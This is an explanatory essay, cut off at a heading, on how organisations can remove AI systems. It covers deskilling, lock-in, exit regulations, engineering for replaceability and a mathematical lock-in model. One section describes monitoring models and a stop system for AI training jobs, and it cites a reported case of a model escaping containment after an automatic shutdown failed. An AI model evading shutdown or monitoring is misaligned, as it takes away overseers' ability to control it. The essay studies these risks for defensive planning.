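# Keeping AI systems removable: dependence, deskilling and lock-in

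## What removing an AI system involves

An organisation removes an AI system when it stops using it for some piece of work, such as reading medical scans, answering customers or writing software. It may do so because of a fault, a price rise, a new law or a supplier's decision to stop offering the product. It is often easy to disconnect the model, revoke its permissions or shut down the hardware, but continuing the work without it can be harder. A hospital's patients still need their scans read the next day, and whether anyone can read them depends on who is on the staff, what they still know how to do, and what other software the hospital can run.

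In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it is part of. They accept that an off switch is a practical safeguard in many settings. But an organisation can keep the legal right and physical means to use the switch and still find it harder and harder to do so, because it has no workable alternative to the system.

### Three routes

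In UK breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and a further reading, called arbitration, settles disagreements. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres to test replacing the second human reader with an AI tool made by Google. After arbitration, this arrangement performed no worse than two human readers, within the margin the researchers had set. The study did not affect anyone's care, but suppose a centre had adopted the tool and now wanted to remove it.

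A hospital might only want to undo an update. Going back to an earlier version of the same AI system is called version rollback, and it requires that the earlier version still exists in a form somebody can run. *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* lists the groundwork: a register of models, stored versions of both models and data, and logs that nobody can rewrite. But if the supplier hosts the model, even a careful hospital has no access to the most important piece, the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), so the supplier decides whether rollback is possible. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications built on language models, contrasts this with ordinary software libraries. A developer can put off replacing an old library, but every request to a hosted model fails from the day it shuts down.

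Supplier replacement means replacing the removed AI system with another company's. The centre then needs no old version and no extra staff, but it does need to test the new system on its own scans and in its own routine, because results from elsewhere may not apply. In the London study, the same tool raised the number of arbitrations by 142% at one centre and by 22% at the other, which had different rules about which cases go to arbitration. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes similar work at a firm with more than a dozen products built on language models. Roughly every 12 months, the firm has to choose a new model, evaluate it and rewrite its prompts before the old one is withdrawn. Much of that work is the same whether the new model comes from the old supplier or a rival.

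The remaining route is for people to do the task again without AI, which depends far more on staffing than on software. For the cases the tool could handle, Warren and colleagues counted 91,204 human readings under the old system and 45,602 with AI. Going back would therefore double the first-stage reading, and a fall in arbitrations from 5,283 to 3,449 would offset only part of the increase. The UK already has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and Warren and colleagues cite a forecast that the shortfall will reach 40% by 2028. A centre that had reduced its staff to fit the lighter load could not double its reading on demand.

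### What any removal needs

However it removes an AI system, an organisation needs a way to stop the system, a fallback with enough capacity, usable data and records, and someone with the authority and incentive to decide. The fallback does the work once the AI system is gone, and can be people, older software or another AI system.

Stopping a system can be complicated when copies of it run at several sites or feed other automated processes. Stopping also leaves past results in place. If the centre discovers that its tool has been missing a certain kind of tumour, switching it off does not help the women who have already received an all-clear. Someone has to find them, which requires records of which version read which scan. Records also matter when deciding whether to remove a system. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes a large health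 system that replaced some AI applications with better versions and retired others, and credits these changes to its continuing checks on how the applications performed. For public health agencies, the *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* says that plans for retiring a system should cover the transfer of its data.

The fallback also has to survive whatever brought the system down. A second AI tool is little help in a cloud outage if it runs in the same cloud. Sienicki and Sienicki treat both this independence and clear authority to act as conditions of effective intervention. A manager with the authority to order a removal may still lack the incentive, since that manager will often have to answer for the backlog afterwards.

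All this comes down to a test of time: the time to restore acceptable service must be shorter than the outage the work can bear. Disaster-recovery planners have long used a version of it. CMS's *DR Capability Considerations*, a document from the agency that runs the US Medicare programme, defines maximum tolerable downtime as the total outage that the responsible official will accept. TechTarget's *Business impact analysis for business continuity* splits downtime into the time to recover systems and the time to recover the work itself. For a removal, the condition is

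system recovery time + work recovery time < maximum tolerable downtime.

Technical systems may cause most of the delay in rolling back to an earlier version, but the delay in returning to human work comes almost entirely from the work itself. For example, suppose a hypothetical centre screens 500 women a week and employs enough people for one human reading each. Without the tool, it needs two human readings per woman, or 1,000 a week, but can do only 500. After ten weeks it is 5,000 readings behind, and the backlog keeps growing until the centre hires more readers or accepts one reading per woman, which changes its standard of acceptable service.

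The length of an outage also depends on how much notice there is. A centre that schedules a removal can build up the fallback while the tool is still running, which may reduce the outage to almost nothing. The same centre could fail the test badly if its supplier went bankrupt overnight. An organisation that passes has an exit option, meaning that it can in practice remove a system within a time the work can tolerate. The option is credible if those affected, including the supplier, believe the organisation would use it.

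### Dependence, deskilling and lock-in

Both the tolerable outage and the recovery time can change while the system runs. Dependence is the degree to which work would suffer without the AI system, and as it grows, the tolerable outage tends to shrink. Deskilling lengthens the recovery. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which deals with medical training, uses the term for the decay of a skill that a learner once had, through long disuse while AI does the task. For removal, the term should also cover skills that people never learned, because a trainee who never learned to read scans unaided is no more able to take over than a specialist who has forgotten how. An organisation can therefore pass the time test in the year it adopts a system and fail it five years later, even if the system has not changed.

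Lock-in is a state in which the switching cost, meaning the one-off cost of leaving in money, time, lost output and relearning, keeps people with a system even when something better is available. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models mathematically how lost skill can produce lock-in. In the model, agents work either with AI or with their own skill, which grows with practice and decays with reliance on AI, and they tend to copy peers who do better. Fully skilled human work has a value of 1, and a population of experts takes up AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than that. Once everyone relies on AI, the population goes back only if the value of AI-assisted work drops below about 0.32, at the model's default settings. Between those values, people stay with AI although expert human work would be worth more, because anyone who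 leaves has to start again with almost no skill. These figures describe the model, and nobody has measured them in a workplace. They show that a switching cost can fall on leaving rather than on joining, and can grow with every year of use.

Writers mean different things by "AI lock-in". Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared* (2026), use it for reliance that erodes human skill and leaves people exposed when AI becomes unavailable. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) uses "AI infrastructure lock-in" for ties to the companies that provide models, computing power and development tools, and rates these ties as looser than those of traditional business software, because several providers offer much the same thing. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists some of what holds customers in place, including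 accumulated chat history and links to other applications. (There is also a usage, found in Qiu, He and Chugh, in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, that concerns the hardening of beliefs among AI users and has no bearing on removal.)

Loss of skill and dependence on a supplier can each occur without the other. A firm might change suppliers every few months and employ nobody who can do the job by hand. Another might have plenty of skilled people but be unable to change suppliers because its current one holds the records in a format nothing else can read. Evidence that suppliers are easy to swap therefore does little to show whether people could take over.

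### Two older ideas

Much of the debate about skill goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper mainly about control rooms in industrial plants. Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which is usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Experiments had shown that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch on a display where very little happens.

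An expert operator who has spent a long time monitoring an automated process may be a novice again when they have to take over, because physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. Knowledge of the process fades too, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute because this knowledge develops only through use and feedback. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than average. They also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to work this out.

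Automatic shutdown solves the problem where shutting down is simple and cheap. It does not help with an aircraft in the air, which a person or a machine has to keep stable. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. She also reported a concern that the first automated plants were monitored by former manual operators, whose skills later generations would not have. If that is right, a smooth takeover in a system's early years is weak evidence that later takeovers will go well.

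Bainbridge's argument seems to apply most strongly to AI systems that are removed suddenly, and to those old enough that their first users have left. She was reasoning from studies of control and memory, and her paper has no measurements of how fast operators lose their skill. Many of the emergencies she had in mind also unfold in seconds or minutes, whereas a hospital that withdraws a tool over six months has time to retrain people. The argument has otherwise aged well. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of case studies from three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the same ironies remained.

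The other idea, the Collingridge dilemma, concerns timing on a larger scale. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to change while it is new, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it, and that by the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter the car's design and use, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, too many other things had been built around the car. Collingridge called this entrenchment, meaning that changing one technology requires changing all those that have come to rely on it.

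Collingridge thought prediction hopeless, so he advised making decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), Genus and Stirling explain that this means keeping several technical options open and being wary of projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Collingridge admitted that such flexibility is expensive. Croy objected that if nobody can predict the harms of a new technology, nobody can tell how much to spend on flexibility either, and the mistakes may turn out to be rare or trivial.

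That objection is a good argument against the claim that every technology should be easy to reverse, but it has less force for a hospital choosing a scan-reading tool. Croy himself pointed out that ignorance comes in degrees, and the hospital can already foresee a faulty update, an outage and a supplier that drops the product. It can roughly estimate the cost of a way out of each. Harms that nobody has yet imagined are harder to budget for. For those, Croy's more modest advice to keep at least some correctable options among the alternatives may be the most anyone can defend.

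### Three views

One view is that an organisation can remove an AI system in an orderly way if it prepares an exit plan, a written and tested procedure for leaving a system or supplier. Another is that dependence eventually prevents removal. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) take this view furthest in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that a gradual process could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence over crucial systems of society. A third view is that replaceable suppliers are enough, since an organisation that can always bring in another company's AI system doesn't need to be able to return to human work.

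## The view that removal can be planned

Banks and insurers have long had to plan how they would leave their suppliers, and their supervisors treat an exit as something a firm can design, write into contracts and test. Much of the case for doing the same with AI is that a firm has the most bargaining power, and the most people who remember the old way of working, just before it signs a contract. Collingridge worried that nobody at that stage knows which harms to guard against. An exit plan avoids much of this problem because it depends very little on the reason for leaving. A firm that can move its claims handling away from a bankrupt supplier in three weeks can probably also move it away from one whose model turns out to be biased or too expensive.

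Supporters of planning also argue that a firm can manage the loss of skill. If staff have forgotten how to do the work, a proper test of the plan will fail, and the firm can then retrain people, hire others or arrange a different fallback while the AI system is still running. On this view, dependence is a risk like any other, which a firm can measure and pay to keep within limits. This is a good argument if firms actually run the tests, and if the tests would detect a loss of skill.

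### Rules on leaving a supplier

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Article 28 requires exit strategies for technology services that support "critical or important functions", roughly those whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, services or legal compliance. A firm must be able to end such a contract without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming its service to clients (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022). It must document its exit plans, review them periodically and test them "sufficiently", which leaves room for smaller firms to do less. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to remove the service and its data from the supplier.

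Orbiq's *Free DORA Exit Strategy Template (2026)*, a compliance company's guide, adds that a supplementary regulation requires a separate plan for each contract. Each plan must be realistic and cover unforeseen, persistent interruptions. Contracts must also include a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service. DORA sets no single deadline for completing an exit. FinTech Global's *DORA compliance*, a trade press article, suggests asking whether a firm can leave within the recovery tolerance of the function that depends on the service, and essentially the same time test applies to any removal.

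In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, addresses similar issues in its supervisory statement SS2/21. The statement sets out what the PRA expects of firms and is less rigid than a rule. According to *Outsourcing and third party risk management*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, it applies to UK banks, building societies, insurers and the larger investment firms, and to UK branches of overseas banks and insurers.

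The PRA's chapter *Business continuity and exit plans* distinguishes a planned exit, made for commercial or strategic reasons, from a "stressed exit", such as one after a supplier's insolvency. It concentrates on stressed exits, which it treats as a last resort when other continuity measures have failed. The PRA has no preferred form of exit, so a firm may bring the work in-house, move it to another supplier or find some other method. The PRA's priority is that important services continue within the firm's "impact tolerance", the most disruption the firm has decided it can accept.

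The PRA wants firms to start planning their exit while they are still choosing a supplier. They can then look for substitutes, estimate the cost and time of leaving, and decide what would trigger an exit. They should say who can activate the plan and define success in measurable terms, including cost, time and functionality. They should also consider stopgaps, such as a contractual right to keep using the technology for a while after the contract ends. All this assumes that suppliers will agree to the terms. PwC, the accounting firm, points out that the PRA expects firms to alert it when a supplier won't include the required terms in a material contract. Alerting the PRA doesn't give the firm any more bargaining power, though.

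The EU's Data Act puts more of the burden on the supplier than DORA and SS2/21, which put most of it on the customer. The Act covers cloud and other data processing services in every sector, and its switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025. Under the Act as adopted in 2023, a contract can require at most two months' notice, after which the supplier normally has 30 days to complete the switch. A supplier that justifies a longer period on technical grounds can take up to seven months, so a customer might wait about nine months in all. The customer can also extend the transition once, and has at least 30 days afterwards to retrieve its data. Suppliers can charge no more than their costs for switching until 12 January 2027, and can't charge for it from then on.

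These rights help customers replace a supplier, but they cover only part of an AI service. A customer can take its inputs and outputs, but not the supplier's trade secrets or intellectual property, which would normally include the model's weights. Suppliers of basic computing infrastructure have to help the customer get comparable results from the new service, but most hosted models seem to count as software or platforms, whose suppliers mainly have to offer open interfaces and export data in a machine-readable format. Several of these duties do not apply to custom-built services. Even with the ban on fees, customers have to pay for their own testing, prompt rewriting and retraining.

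### Rules on stopping an AI system

The EU's AI Act deals more with stopping a harmful system than with how the system's work will get done afterwards. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" uses. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or credit applicants, or assists in robotic surgery.

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops it or puts its name on it, to make human oversight possible. The people assigned to oversee the system must be able to ignore or reverse its output, decide not to use it, and interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Under *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate,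 and inform the organisations using it where applicable.

The Act also places duties on those organisations, which it calls deployers. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Deployers must also suspend use of a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

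As of December 2026, none of these three articles applies. The EU postponed them in July through the Digital Omnibus on AI, set out in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The EU delayed the rules partly because the European standards bodies had missed their deadlines. By October those bodies had published one of the supporting standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

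When the duties apply, they could cause some of the sudden exits that financial supervisors worry about. Suppose a provider discovers a serious fault in a credit-scoring system and disables it the same day. Under DORA, a bank that uses the system for a critical function should have an exit plan, but an employer that loses its software for sorting job applications in the same way has no matching duty under these articles to keep a fallback. The AI Act can therefore require a stop in sectors where users have no similar duty to plan for one.

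The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary but broader than DORA's exit rules. Unlike them, it covers AI that an organisation has built for itself. GOVERN 1.7 calls for procedures for decommissioning AI systems without creating new risks. MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms to replace or deactivate systems that perform in ways inconsistent with their intended use, and for people who understand their responsibilities for doing so. NIST's companion playbook suggests considering business continuity, other systems that depend on the AI system, data retention and migration to a replacement. An organisation can adopt the whole framework without ever rehearsing a withdrawal.

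### How engineers make a system removable

An insurer might use a hosted language model to sort 10,000 claims a week into three groups: pay, query and investigate. To make the model removable, engineers would start with an interface layer, which is the insurer's own software between the claims application and the model. When the application sends a claim to the layer, the layer puts the request into the form that the current supplier expects, then turns the answer into one of the three labels. To change suppliers, engineers rewrite the layer and leave the application unchanged. They can also connect older software or a queue of human staff to the same layer.

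The layer can't make two models behave alike, though. Both might return a label in the right format but flag different claims as suspicious. The insurer may also have to rewrite its prompts, like the firm in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*.

The insurer also needs its own copies of its data, prompts, reference documents, logs and staff corrections, in formats that other software can read. Many AI systems search documents using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent the meaning of a text. Another model generally can't use them, so the insurer has to keep the original text and compute them again. If the insurer has paid to fine-tune the supplier's model, which means training it further on the insurer's own examples, it can usually keep the examples but not the resulting weights.

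To judge a substitute, the insurer needs a test suite, which is a set of cases with known correct answers. Suppose it keeps 2,000 past claims that experienced staff have labelled, and a candidate model makes a disastrous error on one claim in 1,000. If the test cases are typical, the chance that the model gets through all of them without such an error is

0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 13.5%.

In use, that model would make about ten disastrous errors a week. A clean result on *n* typical cases only rules out error rates above about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 2,000 cases, that is 0.15%, or 15 claims a week. A bigger suite helps, as does adding cases known to be difficult.

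Test suites also go out of date as fraudsters change their methods, and somebody has to decide the correct labels for new kinds of claims. If the insurer copies the labels from its current model, it will be testing whether the substitute resembles that model, including its mistakes. So even replacing a supplier can depend on keeping some people who can judge claims themselves, which plans that treat replacement as purely technical can easily overlook.

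Once a substitute has passed, the insurer can run it in parallel with the old model. Both sort the same live claims, but the insurer uses only the old model's answers, and staff look into the disagreements. This catches problems that old test cases miss. Both systems must be available at once, so a transition period in the contract is very valuable. If the supplier goes bankrupt overnight, the insurer can run the two in parallel only if it already has a copy of the old system that works without the supplier.

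The last step is to move the work to the fallback. A feature switch is a setting that turns off one function without a new release of the software, so the insurer could stop AI sorting for travel claims and leave it on for motor claims. In a staged withdrawal, the insurer uses these switches to move perhaps 5% of claims to the fallback, then 20%, checking errors and delays each time. Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 claims a week and the fallback is a team that can sort 1,500. The team can handle 5%, or 500 claims, but at 20% it will receive 2,000 and fall behind by 500 a week. The insurer can then switch back before the backlog becomes serious.

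A small first stage can also be falsely reassuring, because managers may assign their best people to it. But staged withdrawal seems to be the most informative of these measures for a return to human work, because the people who would take over the work handle real cases.

### What a fast stop leaves undone

OpenAI has built a stop function into its research infrastructure. A central system tracks research jobs that run a model, including training, evaluation and data processing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that this system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds. *Control Room*, OpenAI's more detailed description of the system, counts the 35 seconds from the decision to intervene.

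*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how Control Room stops a job. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a problem, they can raise an alert or have the job paused, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a temporary cache of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, but the company's customer services have separate arrangements for taking a model offline.

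This addresses one part of the removal problem. Control Room also "fails closed", meaning the software refuses requests by default if it breaks down or somebody switches it off or tampers with it. That should help with the kind of failure TechSpot reported in *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), when an automatic shutdown didn't work and a run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

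But the 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act, and a stop cannot undo what a model has already done. Failing closed also suits research much better than most customers' work, because a training run can usually wait until the next day, with some loss of money and time, while a hospital's scans often can't. For a customer, a supplier's ability to stop a model in seconds may make removal harder, because it can take away the notice period that an orderly exit relies on. On the time test, OpenAI has published a fast stopping time, but that figure doesn't measure how long a customer's work would take to recover.

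### Do the tests cover the people?

The rules differ most in how much testing they require, and none of them gets very far on human skill.

| Rule | Who it covers | Test of the exit | What it asks about staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, Article 28 | EU financial firms | Required, in proportion to the firm | Related continuity tests check how staff respond to disruption |
| SS2/21 | UK banks, insurers and some investment firms | Expected "as far as possible" | Firms identify the skills an exit needs |
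| Data Act | Suppliers of data processing services | None required of the customer | Nothing on the customer's staff |
| AI Act, Articles 14, 20 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI | None, though the system must allow a safe stop | Overseers need competence and training |
| NIST framework | Any organisation, voluntarily | No set test | People understand their responsibilities |

None of these provisions expressly requires an organisation to show that its staff can still do the work unaided. DORA probably comes closest. A supplementary standard in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024) requires financial firms to test their continuity plans against "severe but plausible" scenarios, to include services from outside suppliers where applicable, and to verify that staff can respond adequately. If a firm plans to return to human work, a demanding supervisor could read this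 as requiring staff to show that they can do it. But a firm that plans to start a backup system could pass with staff who know only how to start it.

The AI Act requires competence for a different purpose. Under Article 14, overseers should understand the system's limits and be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Someone overseeing a credit-scoring system could meet that standard, and be good at spotting odd scores, without being able to assess a loan application from scratch.

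SS2/21 asks firms to identify the skills they would need, but gives them a lot of freedom over what to test. For example, the PRA says a firm that keeps a second copy of its cloud data elsewhere may focus its testing on whether the two copies agree. That is sensible for a data store, but with an AI system that makes judgements, the copies could match even if nobody on staff could make those judgements. The exit rules in DORA and SS2/21 concern outside suppliers, which leaves a gap for AI that a firm develops and runs itself. Staff can lose their skills just as easily to a system built in-house.

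Evidence on how good exit plans are in practice is thin, and little of it concerns AI. In 2019 the PRA reviewed insurers' plans for the failure of companies that administered policies for them. Its list of good practices included estimating how long an exit would take, providing evidence that key assumptions had been tested and, for insurers planning to bring the work back in-house, considering whether they would need more staff and where those staff would be based. The list suggests that at least some insurers had thought seriously about capacity, but it doesn't show how many had, or whether any of the plans had worked in a real exit. FinTech Global is more pessimistic about DORA, describing legal teams that finish the contracts while operations teams are left with an unrealistic migration timetable. That seems plausible, but it is a trade publication's judgement, not a supervisor's finding.

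Some of the practices from 2019 would also transfer badly to AI. One was a contract term that let an insurer take on the supplier's employees, who knew the work. An AI supplier has engineers, but it may have nobody who has handled a claim. Another was a "step-in right", which lets a customer take over the supplier's operation. The PRA credited insurers that recognised how hard this is when the supplier serves many customers from shared facilities, as the supplier of a hosted model normally does. Insurers planning for the loss of an AI system therefore have fewer places to find skilled people than those in the PRA's review, and more reason to check their own staff's skills.

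Supervisors could ask for such a check under the existing texts. If an insurer names its own staff as the fallback, the PRA could ask it to have those staff sort a sample of last week's claims without AI, then compare their speed and error rate with the figures in the plan. The sample would need to include difficult claims, and the insurer would need to choose the staff at random. If the results were poor in the third year of a contract, the insurer would still have the AI system running while it decided whether to retrain people or change the plan.

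## The view that dependence builds until removal is out of reach

If an insurer discovers in its third year of using an AI system that its staff can no longer sort claims, it can retrain them, as long as it still employs enough people and can afford to pay them to practise. Those who think dependence eventually makes removal impossible expect both conditions to become harder to meet the longer the system runs, even if nobody ever decides to give up the human fallback.

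Kim and colleagues argue that individuals, society and whole nations are already becoming dependent on AI in this way. They want AI safety researchers, who have focused mostly on getting models to behave as intended and on regulating effects such as unemployment, to study this dependence as well. They think disruptions to AI services and geopolitical conflicts could make the damage far worse by taking AI away from many users at once. They support their argument with detailed scenarios, which run from one person's fading skills to failures of national infrastructure. These can show how a loss of skill might spread, but they give little evidence of how fast or how likely that is.

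### Why the fallback might shrink

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the position paper, describes the incentives in more detail. A company that insists on strict human oversight will fall behind competitors that let AI decide. Copying an AI system takes only computing power, while training a human expert takes years. Employers must also pay taxes, social contributions and at least the minimum wage for human workers, and these obligations have few equivalents for AI.

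They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over. A medical student who thinks AI will soon read most scans may choose another specialty, and a hospital may cut its training posts for the same reason. The supply of people who can read scans without AI can therefore start to shrink before the hospital has bought an AI system. This weakens one of the main arguments for exit plans, that an organisation still has plenty of skilled people when it signs the contract.

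Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to society as a whole. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI supplies the work, people lose that leverage. Governments could try to protect human jobs by law, but companies that profit from AI could use their growing wealth to influence the law and public opinion. Each loss of influence makes the next one harder to resist, so the process could be hard to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. As people lose influence, those with the authority to order an AI system's removal might gradually lose the incentive to do so.

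*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress. They do, but the argument only needs progress to continue until AI is better or cheaper than people at most of the work that gives people influence. A slowdown would help only if it came before then. A bigger weakness is that much of this literature assumes that removal is difficult without demonstrating it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), for example, openly assumes that restricting what some AI systems can do, and where people use them, will eventually become undesirable or too difficult.

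In some cases the difficulty is physical. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that designers may leave out the means for people to take over, by building cars without steering wheels or industrial control systems without human interfaces. Even a skilled driver could not take over such a car. This problem is close to what Collingridge called entrenchment, though it is easy to foresee. A buyer can ask for manual controls before the factory is built, and adding them later will probably cost much more.

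### Lambiotte's model

Lambiotte's model, which the first section introduced briefly, shows how far a loss of skill can go towards lock-in without any help from politics or design. Each worker does a task either unaided or with AI. Unaided work pays *s*, the worker's skill, which lies between 0 and 1. AI-assisted work pays *b*, whoever does it. Skill changes as follows:

unaided: d*s*/d*t* = λH(1 − *s*)

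with AI: d*s*/d*t* = −λA*s*

Here λH is the speed of learning and λA is the speed of erosion. If both are 0.2 per week, a complete novice who practises reaches 63% of full skill in five weeks, and an expert who relies on AI loses half their skill in about three and a half weeks.

Workers reconsider how they work at rate λR. Each time, a worker looks at a random colleague and, if the colleague works the other way, copies them with probability

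½ + (β/2) × (colleague's pay − own pay).

The number β sets how much pay matters, and Lambiotte uses 0.8. Workers see what a colleague earns but don't work out what they would earn themselves. An AI user who copies a highly paid expert therefore earns unexpectedly little, because pay for unaided work depends only on the skill they have left.

Suppose everyone is an expert and one worker tries AI. The experts earn 1 and the AI user earns *b*, so AI spreads only if *b* is above 1. Now suppose everyone has relied on AI so long that they have no skill left, and one worker, whom Lambiotte calls a holdout, goes back to unaided work. The holdout's skill after time *t* is 1 − e^(−λH*t*), which starts at zero and takes time to build. Meanwhile, the holdout is surrounded by AI users and may give up.

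When pay has very little influence on copying, the holdout copies an AI user about half the time, and so lasts 2/λR on average. Averaged over the time spent holding out, the holdout's skill is

λH/(λH + λR/2) = ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ = 2λH/λR.

A holdout wins over more than one colleague before giving up only if this average skill exceeds *b*. The population therefore returns to unaided work only if *b* falls below about ρ/(1 + ρ). For λH = 0.2λR, ρ is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. With β at 0.8, the threshold rises to the 0.32 given in the first section, because the least skilled holdouts tend to give up first, which leaves a more skilled group. Lambiotte checked this by putting 20 holdouts into simulated populations of 10,000 AI users. Their chance of returning the population to unaided work fell to zero as *b* rose from 0.30 to 0.34.

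If workers reconsider once a week, the average holdout lasts two weeks, but the skill takes five weeks to mostly recover. This explains much of the low threshold. If workers with the same speed of learning reconsidered every 13 weeks, ρ would be 5.2 and the simple formula would give a threshold of 0.84. The lock-in in this model therefore comes largely from people giving up early, which an organisation can act to reduce.

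Because the two thresholds differ, a population's behaviour depends on its past, an effect called hysteresis. To trace this effect, Lambiotte slowly raised and then lowered *b*, letting workers choose at random in 2% of their decisions so that there was always somebody to copy. AI use reached half the population when *b* rose to 0.86, but fell back to half only when *b* dropped to 0.45. Faster changes in *b* widened the gap, with AI use crossing the halfway mark at 1.11 on the way up and 0.19 on the way down.

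### Relearning, erosion and who holds the skill

The speed of erosion has no effect on the return threshold, because once a population has relied on AI for long enough, its skill is gone whether it took a month or a year to disappear, and every holdout starts from zero. The threshold does depend on how fast holdouts learn. Doubling λH to 0.4λR raises it from 0.32 to 0.49, so good retraining makes a return possible over a wider range of conditions.

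Erosion matters while a population is still divided. At *b* = 0.6, a population can settle with everyone using AI or nobody using it, with a tipping point between the two. With λA = 0.2λR, the tipping point is at 59% AI users if skills have had time to adjust to how people work. Some non-users have only recently stopped using AI, and faster erosion leaves them with less skill. Unaided work then looks worse to everyone watching, so it takes fewer AI users to tip the population towards everyone using AI.

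The outcome also depends on who has the skill. Two populations of 10,000 might each have 7,000 AI users and 6,000 experts, with *b* at 0.6. In the first, all 3,000 non-users and 3,000 of the AI users are experts. In the second, only 1,000 non-users and 5,000 of the AI users are. Lambiotte's simulations imply that the first population will return to unaided work and the second will come to rely entirely on AI, though both start with the same average skill and level of AI use.

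Lambiotte found that the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly

*p*H = 1.13 − 0.80*p*A,

where *p*H and *p*A are the shares of non-users and AI users who are experts. Adjusting for the sizes of the two groups, one expert among the non-users counts for as much as 0.7/(0.80 × 0.3), or about three, among the AI users. Non-users keep their skill by practising, and colleagues can see what it earns. An AI user's skill earns nothing extra while they use AI, so nobody has a reason to copy it, and it keeps fading until they go back.

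If real workplaces behave anything like this, an exit plan that counts qualified staff may greatly overstate how much work they could do without AI. A hospital where all 20 qualified readers have used AI for every scan since last year is probably in a weaker position than one where 10 of the 20 still read scans unaided every week. The figure of three is specific to these settings, but the reasons behind it seem to apply more widely.

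### How a discount can lead to lock-in

AI doesn't have to stay attractive for a population to end up locked in. Lambiotte started with a population that made little use of AI at *b* = 0.6, raised *b* to 1.2 for a limited time, and then returned it to 0.6. A low introductory price could have a similar effect. Lambiotte ran 20 simulations for each duration of the increase, measured in average intervals between a worker's decisions. When the increase lasted 15 intervals, no population stayed with AI. After 16 intervals, 30% did, and after 17, all did.

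The critical duration is roughly

9.1 + 1.4λR/λA.

The first part of the formula probably reflects the time a small group of AI users takes to grow, and the second the time skills take to fade, although Lambiotte notes that the formula alone can't separate the two. For λA = 0.2λR, the formula gives 16.1 intervals. If workers reconsider weekly, that is about 16 weeks, and an insurer that tests its exit plan once a year would find out too late. If they reconsider monthly and skills fade correspondingly more slowly, it is about 16 months. The duration also depends on how many people experiment, and it rose to about 24 intervals when workers chose at random in only 0.5% of decisions.

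The table shows how the speed of erosion affects these results when λH stays at 0.2λR. The return threshold is 0.32 in every row.

| Speed of erosion | AI users at the tipping point | Value of an AI user's skill relative to a non-user's | Critical duration, in weeks if workers reconsider weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1λR | 71% | 0.4 | 21 |
| 0.2λR | 59% | 0.3 | 16 |
| 0.4λR | 48% | 0.2 | 13 |

### How much depends on the modelling

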